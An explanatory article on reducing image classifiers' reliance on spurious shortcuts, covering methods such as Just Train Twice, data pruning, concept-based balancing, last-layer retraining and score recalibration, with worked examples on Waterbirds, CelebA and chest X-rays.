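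The improvement over ordinary training depended on how strongly the shortcut correlated with the label. On the digits, no method helped much until the shortcut matched the label in more than about 85% of the relevant training images. On the eye scans, improvements appeared at around 90%, and at 98% the best methods raised the AUC by 0.4 to 0.5. On the X-rays, several methods already helped at between 70% and 85%. Developers therefore can't use a single correlation threshold to decide when it is safe to skip balancing, and a test set with the correlation reversed is a more reliable guide than the training counts.

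## What can be done when the shortcut has not been labelled?

Developers often lack the shortcut labels needed to balance the groups, and they may not know which shortcut to look for. Most methods first train a very small network, or train a network only briefly, so that it is likely to learn the shortcut and little else. The pictures it gets wrong are probably those where the shortcut fails, such as waterbirds on land, so developers then train a second network with more weight on those pictures. Other methods discard selected pictures, or find recurring parts of the images, such as water or trees, and balance the data over those.

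### Training twice

The best-known method is Just Train Twice, which Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues published in 2021. It has four steps:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way, but stop early and use strong weight decay, so that it doesn't memorise the exceptions.
2. Run this network on the training set and collect every picture it misclassifies. Call this set $E$.
3. Make a new training set in which each picture in $E$ appears $\lambda$ times and every other picture once.
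4. Train a new network from scratch on the new set.

The second network therefore minimises

$$\lambda \sum_{i \in E} \ell(x_i, y_i) + \sum_{i \notin E} \ell(x_i, y_i)$$

If the first network relied only on the background in Waterbirds, $E$ would contain the 240 birds on the wrong background. Including each one 19 times would give 3,496 landbirds on water against 3,498 on land, and 1,064 waterbirds on land against 1,057 on water, so the background would no longer predict the bird. But developers can't calculate the right number of repeats without group labels, and they have to guess when to stop the first run.

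Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, worked out when early errors reveal a shortcut. Their theory describes a very wide network in which separate parts process the primary feature and the shortcut. Let $\beta_c$ and $\beta_s$ be the strengths of the two features, and $\alpha$ the share of pictures in which the shortcut matches the label. At the start of training, the score for the correct label on a picture where the shortcut fails changes at the rate

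$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\beta_c - \beta_s(2\alpha - 1)\right]$$

If this is negative, the network at first gets worse on exactly these pictures, so they show up as errors. In Waterbirds, where $\alpha$ is 0.95, that happens if the background is more than 1.11 times as strong as the bird. If $\alpha$ were 0.6, the background would have to be more than five times as strong.

### Giving less weight to what a small network can learn

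Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021), in *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, weaken the first network by making it small instead of stopping it early. They argue that recognising objects is a hard problem, so a rule simple enough for a tiny network probably won't hold in other conditions. Their low-capacity network has one layer of four small filters and a final classifier, with no nonlinear units. After training it, they give each picture the weight

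$$w_i = 1 - p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where $p(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the small network gives to the correct label. A picture that it classifies with 99% confidence gets a weight of 0.01, and one with 60% gets 0.4. The full-size network then trains on the weighted loss.

This formula can balance a dataset without anyone setting a number of repeats. Suppose the small network learns only the backgrounds in Waterbirds, and its probabilities match the training frequencies. It then gives the correct label a probability of 98.4% for a landbird on land and 85.2% for a waterbird on water. With the resulting weights, the landbirds and the waterbirds count as 55 pictures each on land and 157 each on water, so the background no longer predicts the type of bird. The weights move further from this balance as the small network learns more about the birds.

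Dagaev and colleagues tested the method on all 45 pairs of classes in CIFAR-10. They added a shortcut to 30% of the training pictures in each class, either a three-pixel red or blue line in the corner or a faint pattern of noise. They tried to tell from the weights alone which pictures contained the line. They were right 91.5% of the time using weights from the small network and 70.0% of the time using weights from a full-size network, which is no better than always answering "no line". The full-size network can fit both kinds of picture, so its confidence doesn't separate them.

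Training with the small network's example weights improved accuracy on test pictures where the shortcut pointed to the wrong class, but slightly reduced it on pictures like those in the training set. No training picture carried the other class's shortcut, so the method can work without direct counterexamples if enough pictures lack the shortcut. But it also reduces the weight of pictures whose primary feature is easy. Both this method and Just Train Twice rely on example weights, whose effect can fade if the second network trains until it fits every training picture.

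Before anyone changes the training, a small network can also help reveal a shortcut if it performs almost as well as a large one. On coloured digits, a linear classifier came within 2.9 points of a 56-layer network. The large network was 99.9% accurate on coloured test digits but only 38.4% on ordinary ones.

### Why a few hard pictures can carry a shortcut

These methods work only if the shortcut is strong enough to control the first network's predictions. Mulchandani and Kim (2025) studied weaker shortcuts in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*. In one experiment, they trained a network to tell men from women in CelebA photographs. Only about 10% of the men in the training set wore glasses, and none of the women did, yet the network made many more mistakes on women with glasses.

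The first network's errors don't reveal this shortcut, because the network can classify most men correctly without using it. Mulchandani and Kim could not use errors to pick out the pictures with glasses even when half of the men wore them. Fazla and Hashemi's formula gives a similar result. If there are equal numbers of men and women and 10% of the men wear glasses, glasses match the label in 55% of the pictures. The glasses would then have to be ten times as strong as the primary feature before the network misclassified the men without them.

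Mulchandani and Kim then tested which training pictures cause a network to learn a shortcut. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 and measured how hard each picture was by its error early in training, $\lVert p(x) - y \rVert_2$, the distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. They then drew a line through the middle of 100 pictures of one class, about 2% of that class, and trained a new network. To measure how much this network relied on the line, they added the same line to every test picture of another class and counted how many the network assigned to the first class.

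The network relied heavily on the line when the 100 pictures were the hardest ones, but hardly at all when they were the easiest. The likely reason, which also explains gradient starvation, is that pictures the network already classifies well have little influence on training. The line therefore adds little on easy pictures but offers a quick way to lower the loss on hard ones.

Mulchandani and Kim propose discarding a small part of the training data that contains these hard pictures. They state that this requires no information about which pictures carry the shortcut, but Fazla and Hashemi describe the study as one in which group labels are available. The disagreement matters for datasets like Waterbirds, where a picture can have a high error because of its background rather than because the bird is hard to recognise.

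### Scoring the two features separately

Fazla and Hashemi try to separate these two kinds of difficulty. They first train a network for a tenth of the usual number of epochs, and after every epoch they raise the weight of the pictures with the lowest loss. This makes the network rely more on the shortcut. They use a picture's average loss in this network as its shortcut score, which is high when the shortcut doesn't help.

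They then freeze this network and add the logarithm of its probabilities to the scores of a second network during training. If the frozen network gives the correct label a probability of 0.95, the second network's loss starts at about 0.05 and can't fall much further. At a probability of 0.05, the loss starts at 3.0, and the second network must use other evidence to reduce it. The second network's average loss on a picture is the primary score.

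To select a training set, the researchers group the pictures by how their loss changes as the first network trains, and take those with high shortcut scores first. If they keep at least 40% of the data, they fill the remaining places with pictures that have easy primary features. If they keep less, they fill those places evenly from 50 levels of difficulty, because a small set of easy pictures would be too uniform.

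The table gives worst-group accuracy on four datasets. The coloured digits have ten classes, MetaShift shows cats and dogs indoors or outdoors, and UrbanCars-B shows city and country cars on city or country backgrounds. For the known-groups column, the researchers kept the pictures where the shortcut fails and filled any remaining places with randomly chosen ones.

| Dataset | All pictures | 10%, selected by the two scores | 10%, known groups | 10%, random |
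|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.15% | 91.91% | 92.67% | 62.15% |
| Coloured digits | 56.61% | 83.37% | 71.68% | 1.82% |
| MetaShift | 73.15% | 79.40% | 70.14% | 65.97% |
| UrbanCars-B | 66.00% | 84.27% | 84.00% | 51.07% |

Much of the gain on Waterbirds probably comes from balance. A tenth of the training set is about 480 pictures, so the 240 exceptions can make up half of it. Keeping 60% of the data reduces their share to 8%, and worst-group accuracy falls to 83.52%. The smaller set doesn't shorten the final training, because the researchers train for ten times as many epochs. Computing the scores also takes slightly more computation than another ordinary run.

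To isolate the contribution of the primary score, the researchers used the true groups to select the exceptions, then filled the remaining places either by primary score or at random. At 10% of the data, using the score rather than choosing at random raised worst-group accuracy from 71.68% to 88.26% on the coloured digits, where they always chose the easiest pictures. It raised accuracy by 1.2 points on UrbanCars-B and lowered it by 0.6 points on Waterbirds.

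Mulchandani and Kim's advice to discard hard pictures conflicts less with Fazla and Hashemi's practice of keeping some than it seems to. When Fazla and Hashemi keep 40% or more of the pictures, they also discard those with a working shortcut and a hard primary feature. This appears to help on UrbanCars-B, where keeping 60% of the pictures gave 80.40% on the worst group, against 72.80% with known groups and random filling. On Waterbirds the two figures were almost the same. Fazla and Hashemi keep hard pictures for variety only in much smaller sets, where the exceptions make up so much of the set that the shortcut predicts little.

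A real conflict would arise if developers measured difficulty by ordinary training error on data with a strong shortcut. On Waterbirds, discarding the 20% of pictures with the highest early error reduced worst-group accuracy to 28.56%, compared with 79.44% after discarding 20% at random. The high-error pictures included the exceptions the network needed. Mulchandani and Kim avoided this problem in their CIFAR-10 experiment by measuring difficulty before they added the line. Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2025) report more generally in *DROP* that existing methods for discarding training data can produce highly biased classifiers.

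### Using discovered concepts instead of labels

In *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations*, Arefin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use learned concepts instead of the first network's errors. They train a network without labels to divide each picture into a few regions (four for Waterbirds) and to match each region to the nearest entry in a learned list of concepts. Some entries turn out to correspond to water or trees. One picture can belong to several concepts, so the concepts don't have to coincide with the groups.

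To build a training batch, they pick a concept at random, then a label within that concept, then a picture with both. The probability of picking label $y$ within concept $c$ is

$$p_{c,y} = \frac{|T_{c,y}|^{-\lambda}}{\sum_{y'} |T_{c,y'}|^{-\lambda}}$$

where $|T_{c,y}|$ is the number of pictures with that concept and label, and $\lambda$ is a setting with a default of 1. The stated aim is to represent the labels evenly, but the printed rule goes further. If a concept contained exactly the pictures with water, the rule would choose a landbird 85% of the time, because there are 184 landbirds and 1,057 waterbirds on water. The choice would be even with $\lambda = 0$, or if the weight applied to each picture instead of each label.

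Without any labelled groups, the method reached 89.0% to 90.6% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds, depending on when the researchers stopped training, compared with 62.6% for ordinary training. On a version of UrbanCars with two shortcuts, the background and a nearby object such as a fire hydrant or a cow, its worst-group accuracy was 80.0%, about three points above the best earlier method. Just Train Twice performed poorly there. On ImageNet-9, which has no defined groups, accuracy on pictures with randomly swapped backgrounds rose only from 79.2% to 80.1%. Arefin and colleagues expect the method to help less when concepts don't occupy separate regions of the image, as with hair and gender in CelebA.

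Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, look for the shortcut in a network that has already finished training. They need a separate set of pictures with ordinary class labels. For each class, they cut up the pictures that the network assigns to it and break the internal features of these patches down into ten concepts, each a list of non-negative numbers. Then they take the pictures that the network misclassified and adjust the internal features $a$ slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

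$$a' = a - d\,\nabla_a L$$

Here $d$ is the step size and $L$ the loss. Suppose the network relies on the background. If it mistakes a waterbird on land for a landbird, the adjustment should switch on the concept for water. If it mistakes a landbird on water for a waterbird, the adjustment should switch that concept off. A concept's score for a class is the average of two rates. The first is how much more often the adjustment switches the concept on than off in images of that class that the network missed. The second is how much more often it switches the concept off than on in images that the network wrongly assigned to that class.

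Vitry and colleagues remove the concepts with a score above 0.55 from the network's internal features whenever it classifies a picture, instead of resampling the training data. This raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8% on Waterbirds and from 43.4% to 53.8% on CelebA, while removing the same number of random concepts gave 43.7% and 45.4%. The concepts showed bamboo and waves on Waterbirds, while on CelebA they seemed to show the shape and length of hair and were only weakly related to gender. Developers could also look at such patches to decide which shortcut to label, and then balance the groups in the usual way.

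### Are the errors really the exceptions?

A network may misclassify a picture because the shortcut fails, because the object is hard to see, or because the label is wrong. Flagged pictures can therefore be a mixture, as Kumar (2026) shows in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*. His method trains a network fully, blurs each training picture and flags it if the prediction changes. The idea is that a network memorises exceptions by their fine details, so blurring them easily changes its predictions. On Waterbirds, the method flagged 462 pictures, made up of 169 of the 240 exceptions and 293 ordinary pictures.

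Kumar then divided each kind of bird into flagged and unflagged pictures and trained a new network with the four sets weighted equally. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true groups were used. Judging by his counts, false alarms seem to do more harm than missed exceptions, although he argues that false alarms do little harm and that missing an exception is worse. In the reweighted data, the background still gives the right label about 78% of the time. Removing only the false alarms would lower that to about 50%, whereas finding every exception but keeping the false alarms would lower it only to about 75%.

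The results for each group fit this calculation. Two thirds of the flagged landbirds were false alarms, and accuracy on landbirds on water rose by only 3.2 points, compared with 11.9 using the true groups. About half of the flagged waterbirds were real exceptions, and accuracy on waterbirds on land rose by 23.5 points. These figures come from a single run on one dataset.

Fazla and Hashemi's comparisons show that training on pictures that are merely hard can greatly reduce worst-group accuracy. On UrbanCars-B, training on the 10% of pictures with the highest early error gave a worst-group accuracy of 28.53%, compared with 51.07% for a random 10%. The same selection worked well on Waterbirds, at 88.13%, but the UrbanCars-B result makes this weak evidence that high error identifies exceptions in other datasets. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) relies instead on the tendency of pictures influenced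 by a shortcut to be more scattered in the network's internal features.

Wrong labels are harder to deal with. If 1% of the landbirds on land in Waterbirds were labelled "waterbird", these 35 pictures would join the 56 real waterbirds on land and make up 38% of that group. Every method that gives exceptions more weight would also give these pictures more weight, even group balancing with perfect background labels. Arefin and colleagues say that methods that infer groups from a model's errors can fail when examples are noisy. Discarding the hardest pictures would probably remove many wrong labels, but on a dataset like Waterbirds it would also remove real exceptions.

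### Choosing settings without labelled groups

Many methods that don't use group labels in training still use them on a validation set, to decide when to stop training or how much weight to give the errors. Idrissi and colleagues, whose benchmark includes Just Train Twice, found that this choice can matter more than the training method. Arefin and colleagues compare worst-group accuracy on CelebA with and without such labels. Learning from Failure, a method by Nam and colleagues, trains two networks, giving more weight in the second one's training to pictures on which the first has a high loss.

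| Method | With labelled validation groups | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | 81.5% | 40.6% |
| Learning from Failure | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| Balancing over concepts, stopped by average accuracy | 88.0% | 81.1% |
| Balancing over concepts, stopped by inferred groups | 88.0% | 89.2% |

Without labelled groups, both error-based methods did worse than ordinary training, which reached 47.7%. The average accuracy of Just Train Twice was almost the same in both cases, 88.1% and 88.0%, so it did not reveal the collapse. The figures for the two error-based methods come from other papers, so differences in set-up may explain part of the drop. XRM, a method by Pezeshki and colleagues, replaces the missing labels with groups inferred from errors in both the training and the validation set, and it reached 89.8%.

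Dagaev and colleagues used no shortcut labels and chose the stopping point on validation pictures with the same shortcuts as the training set. Their method still helped, though only on shortcuts they had added themselves. Mulchandani and Kim's method finds pictures to discard without shortcut labels, but developers still have to decide how many to discard. Kumar used no group labels at any stage but tried only one strength of blur. Vitry and colleagues used the known backgrounds in Waterbirds to help set their threshold and then reused it on CelebA, where worst-group accuracy still rose by 10.4 points.

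Fazla and Hashemi did no tuning and took their training settings from earlier studies, which may have used labelled groups. Developers still have to choose how much of the data to keep, and they would choose wrongly if they went by average accuracy. On Waterbirds, ordinary training on all the pictures had an average accuracy of 97.97%, compared with 92.83% for the selected 10%, but its accuracy on the worst group was almost 11 points lower.

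## Does balancing change what the network encodes, or only what it uses?

Most methods described so far train a whole network on balanced or reweighted pictures. If worst-group accuracy rises, the network may have learned better internal features for the bird, or its final layer may just put less weight on the background. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by keeping the internal features fixed and refitting only the final layer. Correcting only the final layer takes little compute, but a later developer can easily undo the correction.

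### Refitting only the final layer

Kirichenko and colleagues proposed last-layer retraining, which they call deep feature reweighting. It has four steps:

1. Train a network on the full training set in the ordinary way.
2. Discard its final layer and keep everything before it fixed.
3. Take pictures with known groups that the network did not train on. Keep all of the smallest group and equally many from each of the others.
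4. Compute the internal features of these pictures and fit a new linear classifier to them.

On Waterbirds the balanced set has about 500 pictures, but the 50-layer network computes 2,048 internal features for each one. With more features than pictures, a linear classifier can easily fit chance patterns in the sample. The researchers therefore penalise the absolute size of the weights, which sets many of them to exactly zero, and average the classifiers trained on ten random balanced subsets. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 87.7% instead of 92.9%.

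The table gives worst-group accuracy before and after refitting, for networks with different training histories.

| Network | Waterbirds, before | Waterbirds, after | CelebA, before | CelebA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on ImageNet, then trained on the dataset | 74.9% | 92.9% | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| The same, but without the rare groups in training | 31.9% | 89.9% | 21.7% | 89.0% |
| Trained on the dataset from scratch | 6.9% | 53.9% | 39.8% | 85.0% |
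| Pretrained on ImageNet only | – | 88.7% | – | 73.1% |

Group DRO, which needs group labels for the whole training set, reached 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA in the same comparison. In the first row, refitting lowered average accuracy by about four points on each dataset.

Refitting the final layer can't add information to the internal features. If a new final layer recognises waterbirds on land, the fixed part of the network must already have encoded what sets them apart, and the old final layer gave the bird too little weight compared with the background. The second row is strong evidence for this. That network's training data contained no waterbirds on land or landbirds on water, yet the network reached 89.9% after its final layer was refitted on data that included a few of each.

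On Waterbirds, however, much of the result comes from pretraining on ImageNet. A network that had never trained on Waterbirds reached 88.7% with a new final layer, while one trained on Waterbirds from scratch reached only 53.9%, probably because 4,795 pictures are too few to learn to recognize birds. CelebA is better evidence that ordinary training on biased data teaches a network the primary feature, since a network trained from scratch there went from 39.8% to 85.0%.

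The inference has a limit, which appeared in an experiment with pictures made of two halves. The top half showed a 0 or a 1, which served as an easy shortcut, and the bottom half showed the object to classify. When the top half always matched the label in training, the network relied on it and scored 0% on the worst group. A refitted final layer could still classify the bottom half accurately when it showed digits or clothing, but not when it showed cars and trucks. When the shortcut matched the label in only 99% of the pictures, a refitted final layer could classify the cars and trucks too.

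The balanced pictures should be new to the network. When the researchers took them from the training set instead, worst-group accuracy was 90.2% on Waterbirds and 80.7% on CelebA. The network had already fitted the rare training pictures, so its internal features for them differed from its features for new pictures of the same kind. Retraining every layer from scratch on the small balanced set did not help either, with worst-group accuracy of 35.6% on Waterbirds and 77.8% on CelebA.

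### Backgrounds and textures in ImageNet

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested the method on ordinary photographs sorted into nine broad ImageNet classes. They kept the features of a standard ImageNet network and fitted one final layer on the original pictures and another on pictures whose objects they had combined with random backgrounds. Then they replaced the background of each test picture with another photograph, a painting, and each of five plain colours. The prediction stayed the same in 87.5% of cases with the layer fitted on original pictures and in 92.4% with the layer fitted on random backgrounds. Reliance on the background therefore fell without any change to the internal features, but it did not disappear.

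Refitting only the final layer did much less to correct reliance on texture. ImageNet networks tend to classify an object by its texture, and when texture and shape conflict, only 21.4% of a standard network's decisions match the shape. Refitting the final layer on pictures with scrambled textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those pictures raised it to 81.4%. Strong reliance on shape seems to require features that the standard network lacks.

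### Do whole-network methods learn better features?

In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) used refitting to compare what networks encode. They trained networks on four image datasets and two text datasets, using either ordinary training, reweighting or group DRO. Then they gave each network a new final layer, fitted on balanced data, and compared worst-group accuracy again. Any remaining difference would have to come from the internal features.

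Refitting the final layer removed almost all of the group methods' advantage over ordinary training. On Waterbirds, group DRO reached 90.6% and ordinary training 68.8% before refitting, compared with 90.0% and 91.1% after. After refitting, no group method beat ordinary training by more than one or two points on any dataset. Refitting did not improve the best group DRO networks, because their final layers were already nearly optimal. The exception was satellite images, where the test pictures came from later years than the training pictures.

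These results also help explain why reweighting depends so much on early stopping. Networks trained too long with group weights did badly on the worst group, but fitting a new final layer restored accuracy in most of them, so they still encoded the primary feature. Training without weight decay had a similar effect. On CelebA, the network trained this way had the lowest worst-group accuracy before refitting, about five points below the best setting, and the highest afterwards.

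Waterbirds is a poor dataset for this question, as Izmailov and colleagues point out. One large network, pretrained on an extended version of ImageNet that includes many of the Waterbirds species among its classes, scored 94.0% with a new final layer before it had trained on any Waterbirds images and 94.3% after training on them. By contrast, on CelebA, the satellite images and a set of chest X-rays, training on the dataset improved the features of every network. The conclusion also covers only methods that change how much each example or group counts. Izmailov and colleagues leave open whether some other method could teach a given network better features.

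The results above concern the primary feature. Izmailov and colleagues also fitted linear probes for the shortcut before and after ordinary training. On Waterbirds and the satellite images, training did not make the shortcut clearly easier or harder to decode. On CelebA, gender became harder to decode in many of the networks, even though it predicts hair colour in that dataset and ordinarily trained networks do badly on blond men.

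Changing the training data can reduce how much a network encodes a feature, and the reduction can be larger when the network learns from scratch than when it is pretrained. In the JPEG experiment by Stojnić and colleagues, a probe could barely recover the compression setting from networks trained on data where compression was independent of the class. A pretrained network starts with features for backgrounds and faces, and balancing does not penalize keeping them.

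### Why a probe that finds the shortcut doesn't show reliance

In the earlier example with two internal features, a probe could read the background perfectly even when it had no influence on the score. A real network leaves far more room for this. Take two pictures of the same bird, $x$ on land and $x'$ on water, and let $\delta = \phi(x') - \phi(x)$ be the difference between their internal features. With final-layer weights $w$, the score changes by

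$$s(x') - s(x) = w \cdot \delta$$

If $w \cdot \delta$ is zero, the background has no effect on the score, however large $\delta$ is. With 2,048 internal features and a single $\delta$, the weights can vary in 2,047 independent directions without making the score depend on the background. Edited pictures can be used to measure $w \cdot \delta$ directly, and concept vectors can be used to estimate the direction of $\delta$.

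Last-layer retraining shows that balancing can change what a real network uses without changing what it encodes. The internal features stay the same, so a probe on them must give the same result before and after retraining, but worst-group accuracy on CelebA rises by 41 points.

A probe can detect features that the network's training task didn't require. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network to distinguish 0 from 1 using only the top halves of their two-part pictures. A linear classifier on the network's internal features could distinguish 7 from 9 in the bottom half with 92.5% accuracy, and coats from dresses with 92.1%. Features that respond to strokes and edges are useful for many distinctions, so a successful probe doesn't show that the network learned the probed feature from its training task.

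### How a new final layer can bring the shortcut back

A developer may replace a network's good final layer with a new one fitted on biased data. If gender can still be read from the internal features and still predicts hair colour, the new layer can lower its loss by using gender again. Deng, Lin and Yang (2026), in *BiasFlow*, tested this on CelebA. They trained 18-layer networks with several methods, froze them, and fitted a new final layer to each on the ordinary, unbalanced training set. They also fitted a separate linear probe for gender. In another test, they trained the whole network for 30 more epochs in the ordinary way.

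They also tried to change the encoding with a penalty during training:

$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{\lVert \mu_{c,1}-\mu_{c,0}\rVert^2}{d}$$

Here $C$ is the number of labels, $d$ is the number of internal features, and $\mu_{c,1}$ and $\mu_{c,0}$ are the average internal features of men and women with label $c$. If the two averages are equal for the label "blond", every linear final layer gives blond men and blond women the same average score. Individual scores can still differ, for instance if one group's features are more spread out.

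The first, second and fourth columns give worst-group accuracy, averaged over three runs.

| Training method | As trained | New final layer on biased data | Gender probe | After 30 more epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.9% | 40.0% | 93.2% | 40.9% |
| Ordinary, with penalty | 54.6% | 44.6% | 80.0% | 42.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | 80.6% | 42.2% | 91.9% | 43.7% |
| Last-layer retraining, with penalty | 81.9% | 44.4% | 67.5% | 63.5% |
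| Group DRO | 86.3% | 40.7% | 92.5% | 42.6% |
| Group DRO, with penalty | 88.0% | 64.1% | 72.2% | 44.4% |

Group DRO had trained the whole network, but when the network was given a new final layer fitted on biased data, it did about as badly as a network trained the ordinary way. Gender was almost as readable as before. This agrees with Izmailov and colleagues' finding that most of the benefit of such methods comes from the final layer.

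With group DRO, the penalty protected against a new final layer but did little against further training. With last-layer retraining, the reverse was true, although the 63.5% result varied widely between runs (standard deviation 12.7 points). The probe results didn't predict which network would resist. Gender was less readable in the penalised network with last-layer retraining than in the one with group DRO, but the first network did 20 points worse with a new final layer.

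Deng and colleagues are cautious about what their measurements prove. A probe's ability to predict gender doesn't show that the original classifier used it. The drop from 86.3% to 40.7% can't be attributed to gender alone, because fitting a new layer also changes the optimisation and the margins between classes. Lower probe accuracy means that gender is harder to predict with that probe, but the network may still encode it. Since 58% of the people in CelebA's training pictures are women, a probe that always predicted "woman" would be right more than half the time.

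A low penalty is not independent evidence either, since training minimises it directly. The penalty also depends on the scale of the internal features. If they all shrink to a tenth of their size, the penalty falls to a hundredth of its value, but a final layer with weights ten times as large makes the same predictions. The researchers did not compare their penalty with other methods that act on internal features.

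One table mistakenly lists the published CelebA figure for last-layer retraining as 92.9%, which is the Waterbirds figure. The correct CelebA figure is 88.3%.

### Correcting the scores without touching the network

Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, corrected only the network's output scores and left every layer, including the last, unchanged. Their networks detected pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. Doctors treat the condition with a chest drain, a tube that is visible on the scan, so a network can learn to recognise the treatment instead of the disease. In the training data, 75% of patients with a collapsed lung had a drain, compared with 25% of patients without a collapsed lung.

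If both labels are equally common, 75% of the patients with a drain are ill and 25% of those without. Ordinary training tends to make a network's probabilities match such rates, so a drain raises the predicted probability and its absence lowers it. To remove this difference, the researchers convert each group's probabilities to a common disease rate. If $r$ is the original probability, $\pi_g$ the disease rate in the patient's group and $\pi^*$ the common rate, the new probability $r'$ satisfies

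$$\ln\frac{r'}{1-r'} = \ln\frac{r}{1-r} + \ln\frac{\pi^*}{1-\pi^*} - \ln\frac{\pi_g}{1-\pi_g}$$

With a common rate of 50%, this subtracts 1.10 from the log-odds for patients with a drain and adds 1.10 for those without. A 75% prediction for a patient with a drain and a 25% prediction for a patient without one both become 50%. In practice, Kina and Petersen fit a more flexible curve to each group's validation scores, weighting the data so that ill and healthy patients count equally.

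AUC (also written AUROC) is here the chance that an ill patient gets a higher score than a healthy one. When the ill patients had no drain and the healthy ones did, an ordinarily trained network scored 0.23, far worse than guessing. Recalibration raised this to 0.73. When the ill patients had drains and the healthy ones didn't, recalibration lowered the AUC from 0.995 to 0.73, because the drain no longer helped.

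The two AUCs show that the network had encoded something about the disease. If its scores depended only on the drain, the AUCs would add up to 1, because any advantage in one comparison would be an equal disadvantage in the other. They add up to 1.22 before recalibration and 1.46 after it. The exact figures are uncertain because the test set had only 100 images, 25 for each combination of disease and drain. With so few patients, a rough 95% interval for an AUC of 0.73 runs from 0.59 to 0.87.

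Last-layer retraining did worse in this experiment, with an AUC of 0.45 for patients whose drain status is misleading, and Kina and Petersen suggest that this retraining is unnecessary. But recalibration can overcorrect. With MedSigLIP, a pretrained medical encoder that they kept frozen, recalibration raised the AUC from 0.57 to 0.87 for patients whose drain status is misleading and lowered it from 0.89 to 0.76 for those whose drain status is helpful. The corrected scores worked better for the first group, which suggests some reliance on the drain in the opposite direction.

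The method also requires a record of whether each new patient has a drain. If the record is wrong, the correction goes in the wrong direction, and the score in the example above is off by 2.20. The network still relies on the drain as much as before, so removing the drain from the picture would change its output by the same amount. The correction offsets this change only if someone also updates the record.

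### When the encoding matters

A shortcut that the network encodes but doesn't use won't harm the predictions of a classifier that nobody will retrain. Developers can then choose whichever method of lowering reliance uses the fewest resources. The encoding matters if someone will train the network further, reuse its features or gain access to them.

Further training can undo the correction. In Deng and colleagues' experiment, 30 epochs of ordinary training on the original data cut group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 86.3% to 42.6%. A hospital that updates a corrected classifier every year with its own unbalanced scans could lose the correction without noticing, because average accuracy may stay high. To prevent this, the hospital would have to balance the new data too, or refit the final layer after every update.

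The penalty can help or hurt when a network is reused for another task. Deng and colleagues took the networks trained on hair colour and fitted new final layers to detect smiling. The penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 74.0% to 79.6% with group DRO, but lowered it from 71.3% to 68.0% with Just Train Twice. The penalty also removed information about features other than gender. In the group DRO network, a probe's accuracy fell from 88.4% to 67.8% for lipstick and from 85.9% to 82.5% for black hair. Developers who want one set of features for many tasks may therefore prefer to keep the shortcut in the encoding and correct each final layer separately.

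Privacy is one reason to remove information such as gender from a network's internal features. If a company stores or shares these features instead of photographs, anyone who obtains them, along with some labelled examples, can fit a probe to recover that information. For gender in CelebA, the probe would be right 92.5% of the time with group DRO and 93.2% with ordinary training, so balancing offers almost no protection. A linear probe was right 72.2% of the time on the penalised network, but a nonlinear classifier might recover more.

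## How can a change in reliance be measured from the network's predictions?

After balancing a training set, developers can compare a network trained on it with one trained on the original data. The easiest comparison is accuracy in each group, but accuracy can improve for reasons unrelated to reliance. Changing one feature of a test image at a time gives better evidence, as does training more networks on datasets that vary in how strongly the shortcut predicts the label.

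### Accuracy in each group

Worst-group accuracy can rise even if a network relies on the background as much as before. Suppose a network's score is the log-odds that a bird is a waterbird, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. If both kinds of bird were equally common in training, the mean scores would be −6 for landbirds on land, −2 for landbirds on water, 2 for waterbirds on land and 6 for waterbirds on water. Changing the bird moves the mean score by 8, and changing the background moves it by 4.

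Landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 3.3 to 1 in the Waterbirds training set, so ordinary training would lower every score by about $\ln 3.3 = 1.2$. Giving the two labels equal weight, without balancing the backgrounds, removes this shift and changes nothing else.

| Group | Ordinary training | Labels balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 99.98% | 99.9% |
| Landbird on water | 94.5% | 84.1% |
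| Waterbird on land | 65.5% | 84.1% |
| Waterbird on water | 99.2% | 99.9% |

Worst-group accuracy rises by almost 19 points, but the background still shifts every score by 4. The developers could have achieved the same gain without any training by lowering the score threshold for "waterbird" from 0 to −1.2.

Reporting all four groups helps expose this, because moving the threshold raises accuracy on one label and lowers it on the other. If accuracy rises for both waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, the threshold can't be the whole explanation. Another check is the AUC for these two groups, which is the chance that a waterbird on land scores higher than a landbird on water. It doesn't depend on the threshold, and in this example it is 0.92 before and after.

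Worst-group accuracy can also rise because the network has improved overall. Brown and colleagues advise against measures that can mainly reflect changes in overall performance, and give worst-group performance as an example.

Small groups add sampling error. If a network classifies a share $p$ of $n$ test images correctly, the 95% interval extends about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

either way. For an accuracy of 85% on 642 images this is 2.8 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 82.2% to 87.8%.

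When both networks classify the same images, developers can get a more precise comparison by counting the images on which only one of them is right. Suppose that only the old network is right on 30 of the 642 images, and only the new one on 50. The new network is then ahead by 20 images, or 3.1 points, and the interval around this difference is

$$\frac{1.96}{642}\sqrt{30 + 50 - \frac{20^2}{642}} = 0.027$$

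or 2.7 points either way. The gain lies between 0.4 and 5.8 points. If the developers treated the two results as coming from separate sets of images, the interval would widen to 3.7 points and include zero.

### Changing one feature at a time

A more direct test, based on the definition of reliance, is to change one feature at a time. The developers first keep the bird and change the background. Then they keep the background and replace the landbird with a waterbird of similar size in the same position. For each pair of images, they record whether the network's predicted label changes and how much the probability changes.

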